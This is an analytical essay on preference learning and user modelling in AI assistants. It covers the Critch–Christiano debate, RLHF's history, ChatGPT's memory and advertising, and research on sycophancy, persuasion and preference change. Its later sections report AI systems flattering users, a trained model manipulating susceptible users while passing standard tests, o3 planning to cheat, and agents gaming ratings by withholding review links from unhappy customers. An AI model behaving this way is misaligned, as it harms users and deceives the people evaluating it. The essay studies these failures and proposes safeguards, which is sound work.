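Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective". He defines neglect as how far a field's technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed, regardless of how much excitement there is about the field. His neglect score of 0 for preference learning in 2030 therefore means he expects the field to have made all the progress it needs by then.

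The low score for helpfulness applies to less research than it seems to. Critch put the paper that introduced assistance games under human–robot interaction, which he rated 6, and he gave a 7 to computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. His complaint is mainly about research that helps a company learn what its own customer wants.

### Serving each user and protecting everyone

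Critch agrees that preference learning helps align an AI system with a particular person or institution. He doesn't think this is enough for existential safety, which means preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. He expects the worst risks to come from many systems that each serve their own user well. He compares these systems to drivers who pollute the air because each wants to get to work on time.

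Suppose every traveller to Lisbon has a devoted assistant, and each assistant reserves refundable seats on three flights in case a meeting runs late. The planes leave half empty and fares rise, which none of the travellers wanted. More accurate user models would not help, because each assistant already understands its traveller perfectly.

Critch considered only two ways alignment could help humanity survive, and he disliked both: as a metaphor for governing AI, and as a means of building powerful systems to police the world. In a comment on Critch's post, Christiano pointed out a more direct benefit of alignment research. AI systems might become much more competent than people while trying to do things that nobody wants, and this is less likely if developers can control what their systems are trying to do.

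In his replies, Critch said he worried more about extinction from other problems than from systems misaligned with their users or creators. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair. His view is compatible with Christiano's argument, and he and Christiano differ mainly about the size of the risks.

They also differ about how much of the alignment problem companies will solve unprompted. Rohin Shah agreed the commercial incentives are strong, and partly for that reason put the risk of an existential failure of intent alignment at only about 10 per cent without special effort. Another commenter, Nisan, worried that a product could pass a company's internal review, provoke no immediate lawsuits and still be dangerously misaligned. OpenAI's o3, which planned to cheat while knowing the user would object, shows that a commercial model can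 reach the public with that kind of fault. But some later models cheat much less often, which suggests that companies work on such faults once they become visible.

### Earlier release or a better product

Christiano also questioned whether faster progress leads to earlier release. He and Critch were discussing research on robustness, which keeps systems working when conditions change, but Critch objects to preference learning on similar grounds.

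In a hypothetical example, an assistant has one score for understanding users and another for speed. Both scores start at 70 and rise by a point a month through ordinary work. A safety researcher then publishes a method that adds 6 points to the understanding score. The result depends on how the company decides when to release the assistant.

| The company releases the assistant when | Without the new method | With the new method |
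|---|---|---|
| Understanding reaches 80 | Month 10, understanding 80 | Month 4, understanding 80 |
| The two scores add up to 160 | Month 10, understanding 80 | Month 7, understanding 83 |

Critch believes that something like the first rule is roughly right for reliability, so research brings the release date forward and leaves the quality of the released product almost unchanged. Christiano thinks companies weigh several qualities together, as in the second rule, so the assistant still comes out earlier but understands people better when it does. Under either rule, the research leaves less time before release. Whether the better product is worth losing three months depends on how dangerous the product is and what governments would do with that time.

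### Training signals and considered preferences

Critch thinks that technical research helps humanity most by showing that companies can meet a public demand, such as one for fair algorithms, before they can claim that doing so is impossible. Shah used this idea to defend much of preference learning. A law might require AI systems to have some property that is hard to define, such as fairness. Developers would then have to decide which behaviours have that property, train their systems to behave that way, and make sure they still do so in new situations.

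Shah calls the training step the specification problem, which is to find a training signal that gives a system an incentive to behave in a desired way. The usual solutions have the system learn from demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. Shah thought that four of the six papers Critch had listed as examples of preference learning were clearly about this problem. He expected that within a decade such methods would ensure, for example, that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

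This reply is good because it accepts Critch's own account of how research helps. It is a weaker answer to whether companies would do the research anyway, since they also need training signals for their products and would probably develop the general method without safety researchers. But they have less reason to collect the examples that would teach a system to be fair to people who aren't its customers, at least until a law requires it.

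Given Critch's assumptions, Shah was less enthusiastic about a paper he had co-written on learning people's biases from their behaviour. Yet companies may have less reason to do that kind of work. Christiano called the model of human error the "main affair" in inferring goals, but a shop can sell cake without knowing whether its customers are making a mistake by buying it.

The commenter William_S asked whether the argument also covers the preferences people would have after reflection. Most of it doesn't seem to. Predicting clicks doesn't require modelling what people would think after a month's consideration, so the advertising industry's spending is poor evidence that anyone will study this. Critch's other objection still applies, because people who have thought carefully about what they want can still want incompatible things. William_S added that research on fairness and social choice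 will itself require learning people's preferences, but conceded that commercial incentives might produce the necessary methods.

### How much sooner RLHF arrived

RLHF is the best historical test of whether companies would do this research anyway, because safety researchers helped to develop it and companies then made a lot of money from it. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on it from 2017 to 2020. He agrees with Critch that companies would have adopted something like RLHF eventually, but he thinks the early work was still valuable because researchers are better able to study harder alignment problems once they have tried the basic solution. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use much of the same machinery.

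Critics mainly object that this work made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano replies that RLHF was not very important to profits at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compares this to keeping the tax code painful so that voters will oppose new taxes. He made a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI, including early training of language models, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

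One critic in the comments thought the effect was much larger, because RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, easy access and a better underlying model. He guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen. The critic later cited the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which one observer guessed had been trained without RLHF, as evidence that imitation was no substitute for RLHF. However, Microsoft may simply have trained the chatbot badly.

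The critic also accused RLHF's defenders of contradicting themselves by saying that the research would not have happened without them when they described its benefits, but that it would have happened anyway when they answered for its harms. The accusation has force, but the two claims can be reconciled if they concern different dates. If safety researchers developed RLHF two years before companies needed it, they would have gained two years to study its failures, while companies would have gained little until they had models worth selling.

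Christiano's defence is roughly this, and it depends on safety researchers making good use of the head start. He admits that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected methods based on debate, or on dividing a hard question into easier ones, to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. The researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime, which Christiano considers the strongest argument that his work had little impact.

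Christiano doesn't defend all research on RLHF in the essay. He wants new projects to address important failures, such as wrong answers that human raters can't detect, or models that can predict what people want but do something else.

### Memory and advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI has steadily added more preference modelling to ChatGPT since 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* dates the first version of ChatGPT's memory to April 2024, when it mostly saved facts that users told it to remember. A year later, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that reviews those conversations in the background and keeps an updated summary of the user.

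In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to spend a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Earlier chats show that the user likes photographing wildlife, wants strong air conditioning and prefers quiet dinners to crowded bars. ChatGPT suggests a standard tour without memory, but with memory it plans a day at the wildlife parks and arranges outdoor activities around the heat. The system is also meant to detect when the trip is over, so that it doesn't recommend a takeaway in Singapore after the user has gone home to California.

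Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT followed users' known preferences in 71.3 per cent of cases in 2026, up from 55.3 per cent in 2025. Its recall of facts about users rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent over the same period. At that pace, the first figure would reach 100 per cent by 2028, although progress usually slows near the top of a scale. Critch's forecast that commercial work would close the gap by 2030 looks plausible for preferences of this kind.

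The scores also bear on his dispute with Christiano. OpenAI was already offering memory to the public in 2025, when ChatGPT still missed nearly half of the preferences in this test. OpenAI evidently hadn't waited for memory to become highly reliable. But forgetting someone's taste in restaurants does little harm, and companies may be stricter about more dangerous products.

ChatGPT's default model can also use a person's files and, if connected, their Gmail account, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). An assistant with that access could find an email about a two o'clock meeting before booking a flight to Lisbon. Google has also added memory to its Gemini chatbot, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out enhanced memory for ChatGPT*.

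Advertising followed in early 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were set to be available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes tests of agents that talk on behalf of a business to users who have clicked on its ad. But *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ChatGPT chose ads based on the topic of the current conversation, without using past chats or memories. Critch was right that companies would pay to model their users, but in this case the detailed user model was used for the product and not for the advertisements.

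OpenAI justifies memory as a way to make ChatGPT more useful, which is the motive Critch predicted. But this record can't show what would have happened without safety researchers, because ChatGPT grew out of their work on RLHF. Netflix and Microsoft are better evidence, because they were paying for user models long before that work began.

### What customers can't see and other people want

OpenAI says a good memory carries useful context into later chats, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. A system could do well on all three and still serve a habit the user regrets. If the man in the canteen often asks ChatGPT where to buy cake, a memory that meets these standards may help him find more of it. He can correct the summary and say he is trying to cut down, but he has to think to do so. OpenAI also warns that the sources it shows for a personalised answer may not include everything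 that shaped the answer, so he may not know what to correct.

Companies have the most reason to model a preference when customers can tell whether a company has modelled it correctly and will reward the company for doing so. The table applies this test to several kinds of preference modelling.

| What the system has to work out | Would companies pay for it? |
|---|---|
| A user's tastes, projects and constraints | Yes, users notice the difference at once |
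| Needs the user hasn't mentioned | Mostly, though unwanted help annoys people |
| How sure it should be before acting | Partly, since wrong purchases bring complaints but extra questions can lose a sale |
| What the user would want after thinking it over | Only a little, since regret often comes after the sale |
| Whether an answer is right when users and raters can't tell | Only a little, unless the errors surface later |
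| What people who don't use the product want | Very little, unless the law or public anger forces them to |

Competition can correct some faults in the lower rows once they become obvious, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much. Some customers, such as hospitals, will also pay to find errors that an ordinary user would miss. But nobody who buys an assistant is likely to pay for a better model of the people who email them, even though the assistant may read those emails and act on them.

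Critch's 1 out of 10 is reasonable for the first two rows, where a safety grant would mostly pay for work that companies are already doing. His first premise doesn't hold for the last three rows. His high score for computational social choice suggests he would agree about the last row, since that field deals with people whose wishes conflict.

Researchers working on the lower rows can often use commercial methods and spend their money on collecting evidence that companies don't. A travel company learns within minutes whether a customer accepts a flight. To find out what the customer wants on reflection, researchers could ask a month later whether the customer was glad to have taken it. They could also ask the colleagues who had to rearrange a meeting around it.

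## How an accurate user model can be used against the user

Asking a traveller a month after a flight whether she is glad she took it gives good evidence only if nobody has tried to influence her opinion in the meantime. An assistant could use its model of her to work out which evening of the trip she enjoyed most, then remind her of it just before she is asked.

An accurate user model can help a system flatter people, persuade them, or change what they want. For example, the man in the canteen often picks cake and half wants to stop. An assistant could flatter him by agreeing that cake is harmless, because it has inferred that he would like to believe this. It could use what it knows about him to persuade him to buy the brand that pays it a commission. Or it could change his preferences by soothing his worries about his health until he no longer wants to stop, which would make him easier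 to please. Researchers have good evidence about flattery, mixed evidence about persuasion, and mostly theory and simulations about changing preferences.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of flattery, or sycophancy, required almost no modelling of the user. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

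The update had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this reward, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked good by itself. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong.

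OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. It also said memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to offer users more personalisation. The added weight on long-term satisfaction should reduce flattery that people come to resent. Whether personalisation helps depends on how a model uses a user's profile, which several groups have since tested.

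### Memory and agreement

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without the conversations as context, and measured how readily the models took the user's side. Adding a memory profile built from the conversations raised this measure by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

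The students also rated how closely two models' explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Explanations moved towards a student's views only if the model had inferred those views accurately, and the shift was roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Some readers may want explanations that start from their own outlook, though, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that calling this slant excessive is a value judgement.

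*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to elicit agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the sender just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement that the facts or the situation didn't justify, by an average of 7 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The sender's profile raised the rate for all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

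The researchers tailored each message to the person in the profile, so these figures measure how susceptible the models are to flattering people, not how often they do it in daily use. The effect was weaker when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the message. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from users who seemed open to it.

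Some of the damage comes from poor records, because many memory systems reduce a conversation to a few short notes. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a user's earlier mistake led a model that would otherwise have answered correctly to give the answer the mistake suggested. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7 per cent of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation, but 41.2 per cent of the time when it had only the notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. On scientific questions, the rates were 1.1 and 3.5 per cent. The increase may be larger on moral questions partly because the model treats a note about someone's moral views as a standard it should apply.

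The notes tended to keep the user's claim but omit the assistant's objection. Mem0's sycophancy rate on moral questions fell from 42 to 7 per cent when the user had accepted the correction during the conversation. A fuller record would therefore prevent some of this sycophancy, but not the increase that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, because their profiles were correct.

### Manipulating the users who reward it

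None of these experiments trained a model to exploit anyone, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how ordinary feedback could do this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings to responsible advice, but a few gave good ratings to encouragement to give in.

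Even when gullible users made up only 2 per cent of all users, the model learned to encourage them and advise everyone else responsibly. It recognised the gullible users from background information about their character. The result held even when that information didn't say they were gullible.

This kind of manipulation is hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as before training. A tester who talked to 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of meeting no susceptible ones. A test that gives the model no information about the user might never trigger the behaviour.

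Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot's booking tool failed. Instead of learning to falsely tell users that it had booked their tickets, as it did without the filter, the chatbot learned to talk them out of the trip. For example, it could ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which a traveller might easily take for concern.

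The experiments used a small model and simulated users whose weaknesses the researchers had designed, so they show what such training can produce but not how often it does so. They also show that user models remove a protection. A model trained on the ratings of paid strangers usually knows nothing about the person rating it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. If it can recognise individuals, it can learn a different trick for each.

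A system can also raise its ratings by choosing who gets to rate it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a test in which models acted as customer-service agents and were told to end each conversation with a link to rate the service. Another language model played friendly and hostile customers. The researchers counted it as gaming if an agent left out the link more often for hostile customers.

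Suppose 80 happy customers would give five stars and 20 unhappy ones would give one star, for an average of 4.2. If the agent doesn't send the review link to half of the unhappy customers, the average rises to about 4.6, although nobody has received better service. To do this, the agent needs only a very simple user model that guesses who is annoyed.

The study tested eight settings, including customer service, and every model gamed its instructions in most of them. An agent could omit the link for other reasons, such as an angry conversation ending abruptly. The measure also recorded a zero whenever a model omitted the link more often for friendly customers, so random variation could only push the scores up. Explicitly forbidding the relevant trick didn't eliminate gaming, but it reduced the rate across the eight settings for every model except one, whose rate was already low.

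### Persuasion with personal information

Flattering people leaves their opinions unchanged, but persuading them means changing those opinions, and it is less clear that personal information helps a system much with this.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates, either with each other or with GPT-4. Some opponents, human and AI, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent than those who debated a human without it. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

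The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the information than without it. That comparison matters most for user models, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew the claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. Their best estimate is that the information raised the odds by 49 per cent, with a plausible range from a 3 per cent fall to a 128 per cent rise. The experiment was too small to show whether GPT-4's advantage came from the information about its opponents or from the quality of its arguments.

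Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a sample more than 80 times as large in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They measured the political opinions of 76,977 British adults on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation with one of 19 models. In the personalised versions, the model or its training drew on what participants thought about the issue and why, and sometimes on nine other facts about them. Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and never by more than one point.

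Other methods had much larger effects. Telling a model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Rules against using personal data in political chatbots would therefore leave most of their persuasive power intact. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Wei Dai's worry about AI systems that manipulate people's values also applies to systems that argue well without knowing their audience.

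These results don't contradict each other, since the corrected range from the debates includes very small effects. They also don't show what a long-term assistant could do. A questionnaire answer reveals much less about a person than a year of private conversations, and a stranger arguing about tax has less influence than an assistant somebody relies on every day. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, gave a similar warning about their earlier experiment, in which tailoring political messages to people's demographic traits had made no difference. They expected that later models or other methods might give tailored messages an advantage.

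Purchases may also differ from politics. The Lisbon assistant can earn its commission without changing any of the traveller's convictions.

### Satisfied by the wrong lunch

Unlike flattery and persuasion, changing a user's preferences can also change the standard by which the user would complain. Suppose an assistant plans lunches for the man in the canteen for ten weeks, and he rates each week out of ten. He wants to eat less cake, so he would give a week of fruit 6 and a week of cake 2. But the assistant has learned that a week of cake and soothing remarks would stop him feeling guilty about eating it. After that, he would give a week of cake 9 and a week of fruit 3.

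| Plan | Ratings he gives at the time | Judged by his original preferences | Judged by his preferences after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit every week | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Cake every week, with reassurance | 83 | 20 | 90 |
| No assistant, cake every other week | 40 | 40 | 60 |

An assistant that maximises his ratings chooses cake, because his rating of 2 in the first week is followed by nine 9s. His satisfaction is real, and if a researcher asks him at the end whether he is glad, he will say yes. Yet by the preferences he started with, the cake has given him a third of what the fruit would have.

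The plan depends on correctly predicting how he will respond to reassurance, so a better model of him makes it more tempting, as does looking further ahead. Fruit scores higher over one week (6 to 2) and two weeks (12 to 11), but cake scores higher over three (20 to 18). Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, which was part of OpenAI's remedy for flattery, would make this problem worse.

### Whose preferences count

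Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. The usual models assume that a person has one fixed reward function. In theirs, the reward *R* for an event *x* also depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can alter. The total over *T* weeks could then be any of these:

- Σ *R*(*xₜ*; θₜ), which judges each week by the preferences he has that week;
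- Σ *R*(*xₜ*; θ₀), which judges every week by the preferences he had at the start;
- Σ *R*(*xₜ*; θ_T), which judges every week by the preferences he ends up with.

If the preferences never change, the three totals are equal and the designer doesn't have to choose between them. Otherwise, the choice determines what the system has an incentive to do to the person. Carroll and colleagues examined eight possible objectives and found serious faults in all of them. The table gives the main ones.

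| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment, as in a feed that maximises clicks | The system gains by making him easier to please |
| Those he ends up with, as when people rate an answer after reading it | His earlier objections count for nothing, so the system gains even more by changing him |
| Those he had at the start | The system holds him to wishes he has outgrown |
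| Those he would have had without the system | The system can't help him to improve on them |
| Those the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide what he should want |

Siding with the earlier self gives the right answer in the canteen but not in every case, even though it seems the natural protection against manipulation. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy, after he has stopped wanting it. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot whose user begins by endorsing his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot served his first preferences, it would encourage those patterns.

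The ratings don't show whether to trust a person's earlier or later self. Suppose a teacher coaxes a shy boy into a choir. He rates the first week 2 and every later week 9, the same ratings as the man with his cake, but most people would side with the boy's later self. The cases differ in how the change came about and whether it was good for the person, and the ratings record neither.

Making a system plan only a short way ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It removes the incentive to spend a week changing the man's mind, but the system will still offer clickbait, which gets an immediate click but later reduces the user's trust. That was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

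Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which a system may act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as having no system. The rule forbids both of the assistant's plans for the canteen. The original man prefers having no assistant to the cake plan, by 40 to 20, and the reassured man prefers having no assistant to the fruit plan, by 60 to 30. The assistant would have to leave him alone, even though he asked for help. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

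### The case for and against personalised models

As companies add memory to their assistants, researchers have begun to debate whether models should learn individual preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that they should, because a single reward model serves an average user who may not resemble anyone. If 60 per cent of raters like a warm tone, training on everyone's combined ratings makes the model warm towards the other 40 per cent as well. Gârbacea accepts that personalised models could manipulate people, trap them in filter bubbles and keep their values from changing, but considers these risks manageable if personalisation stays within the same safety limits for everyone.

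Such limits work well where the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. A model can vary its tone and examples but tell everyone the same safe dose of a drug. The limits work less well in the canteen example, because no sensible universal rule would forbid telling a man that he may enjoy his lunch. The remark is harmless to most people and is a problem here only because of his own earlier wishes.

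*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles (2026)* presents a method for fitting a model's answers to a person's values, and warns that the method could also be used for persuasion. It describes the potential for persuasion as inseparable from the ability to personalise, so protection has to come from how companies deploy the method, for example by telling users when a model has tailored an answer to their values.

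*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects to the goal itself. It cites decades of research showing that people form many of their preferences through choosing, using tools and talking to others. An assistant that people use every day will inevitably take part in this, so the paper argues that designers should govern how it influences preferences, not only satisfy the preferences that result. It would allow changes that a person endorses on reflection and that leave the person better able to choose. This is a sensible aim, but the reassured man might also endorse his change on reflection, and somebody would have to judge whether that reflection was sound.

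The best defence of personalised models is that a model that doesn't know its user can also do harm. GPT-4o's flattery reached everyone who used the update, including people who should not have been encouraged to act on impulse. A model that knows a user is recovering from an addiction can avoid suggestions that would be harmless to anyone else. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she asks for a burger, only an assistant that remembers this instruction can notice the conflict.

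Some of the evidence against user models also supports this defence. The model that Williams and colleagues trained could recognise susceptible users, and a system with a different objective could use the same ability to take more care with them. Bensal and colleagues found that when a memory system had stored a correct belief, models corrected 72 to 87 per cent of their wrong answers to moral questions and 38 to 43 per cent of those to scientific questions. Removing profiles wouldn't eliminate sycophancy. Without a profile, the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.2 to 48 per cent, a far wider range than the profiles' effects. How developers train a model probably matters more than whether it has a profile.

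### Safeguards beyond accuracy

Some protections limit when a system may use what it knows about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting a profile when the task calls for factual correction. The Lisbon assistant needs the traveller's calendar to choose a flight, but it doesn't need her politics to explain a visa rule. Developers can test this by asking the same factual question with her profile, with someone else's and with none. The examples and tone may change, but the facts should change only if her circumstances alter the answer.

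Memory should also record how the assistant responded to a user's belief. The note "She thinks antibiotics cure colds" is more useful if it adds that the assistant disagreed and why. Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by also storing the assistant's side of the conversation in memory, or by summarising the whole history.

Developers should be wary of rewarding a system with the approval of the person it is modelling. If they use such ratings, they also need judgements from people the system can't identify or influence, and they need to test it on the kinds of users most likely to reward bad behaviour. An average score can hide harm to a small group, since a system that treats 98 per cent of users well and manipulates the rest will score 98 per cent on a test that samples everyone equally.

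Telling users about personalisation is worth doing but may not protect them much. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, participants facing GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about three-quarters of the time. Across all the debates, people who believed they were facing an AI agreed more with their opponent, though this correlation doesn't show that the belief persuaded them. Disclosure also does nothing about a commission. To address that, the company has to forbid its assistant from using personal information for anyone's benefit but the user's, and check that it complies.

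To deal with preference change, developers need a record of what the person wanted before the system began to influence them. They can then measure success by both the earlier and later preferences, and look closely at any case where the two differ. Similarly, when the man in the canteen asks for cake in the third week, the assistant can mention that he had wanted to cut down, ask whether he has changed his mind, and order the cake if he says yes.
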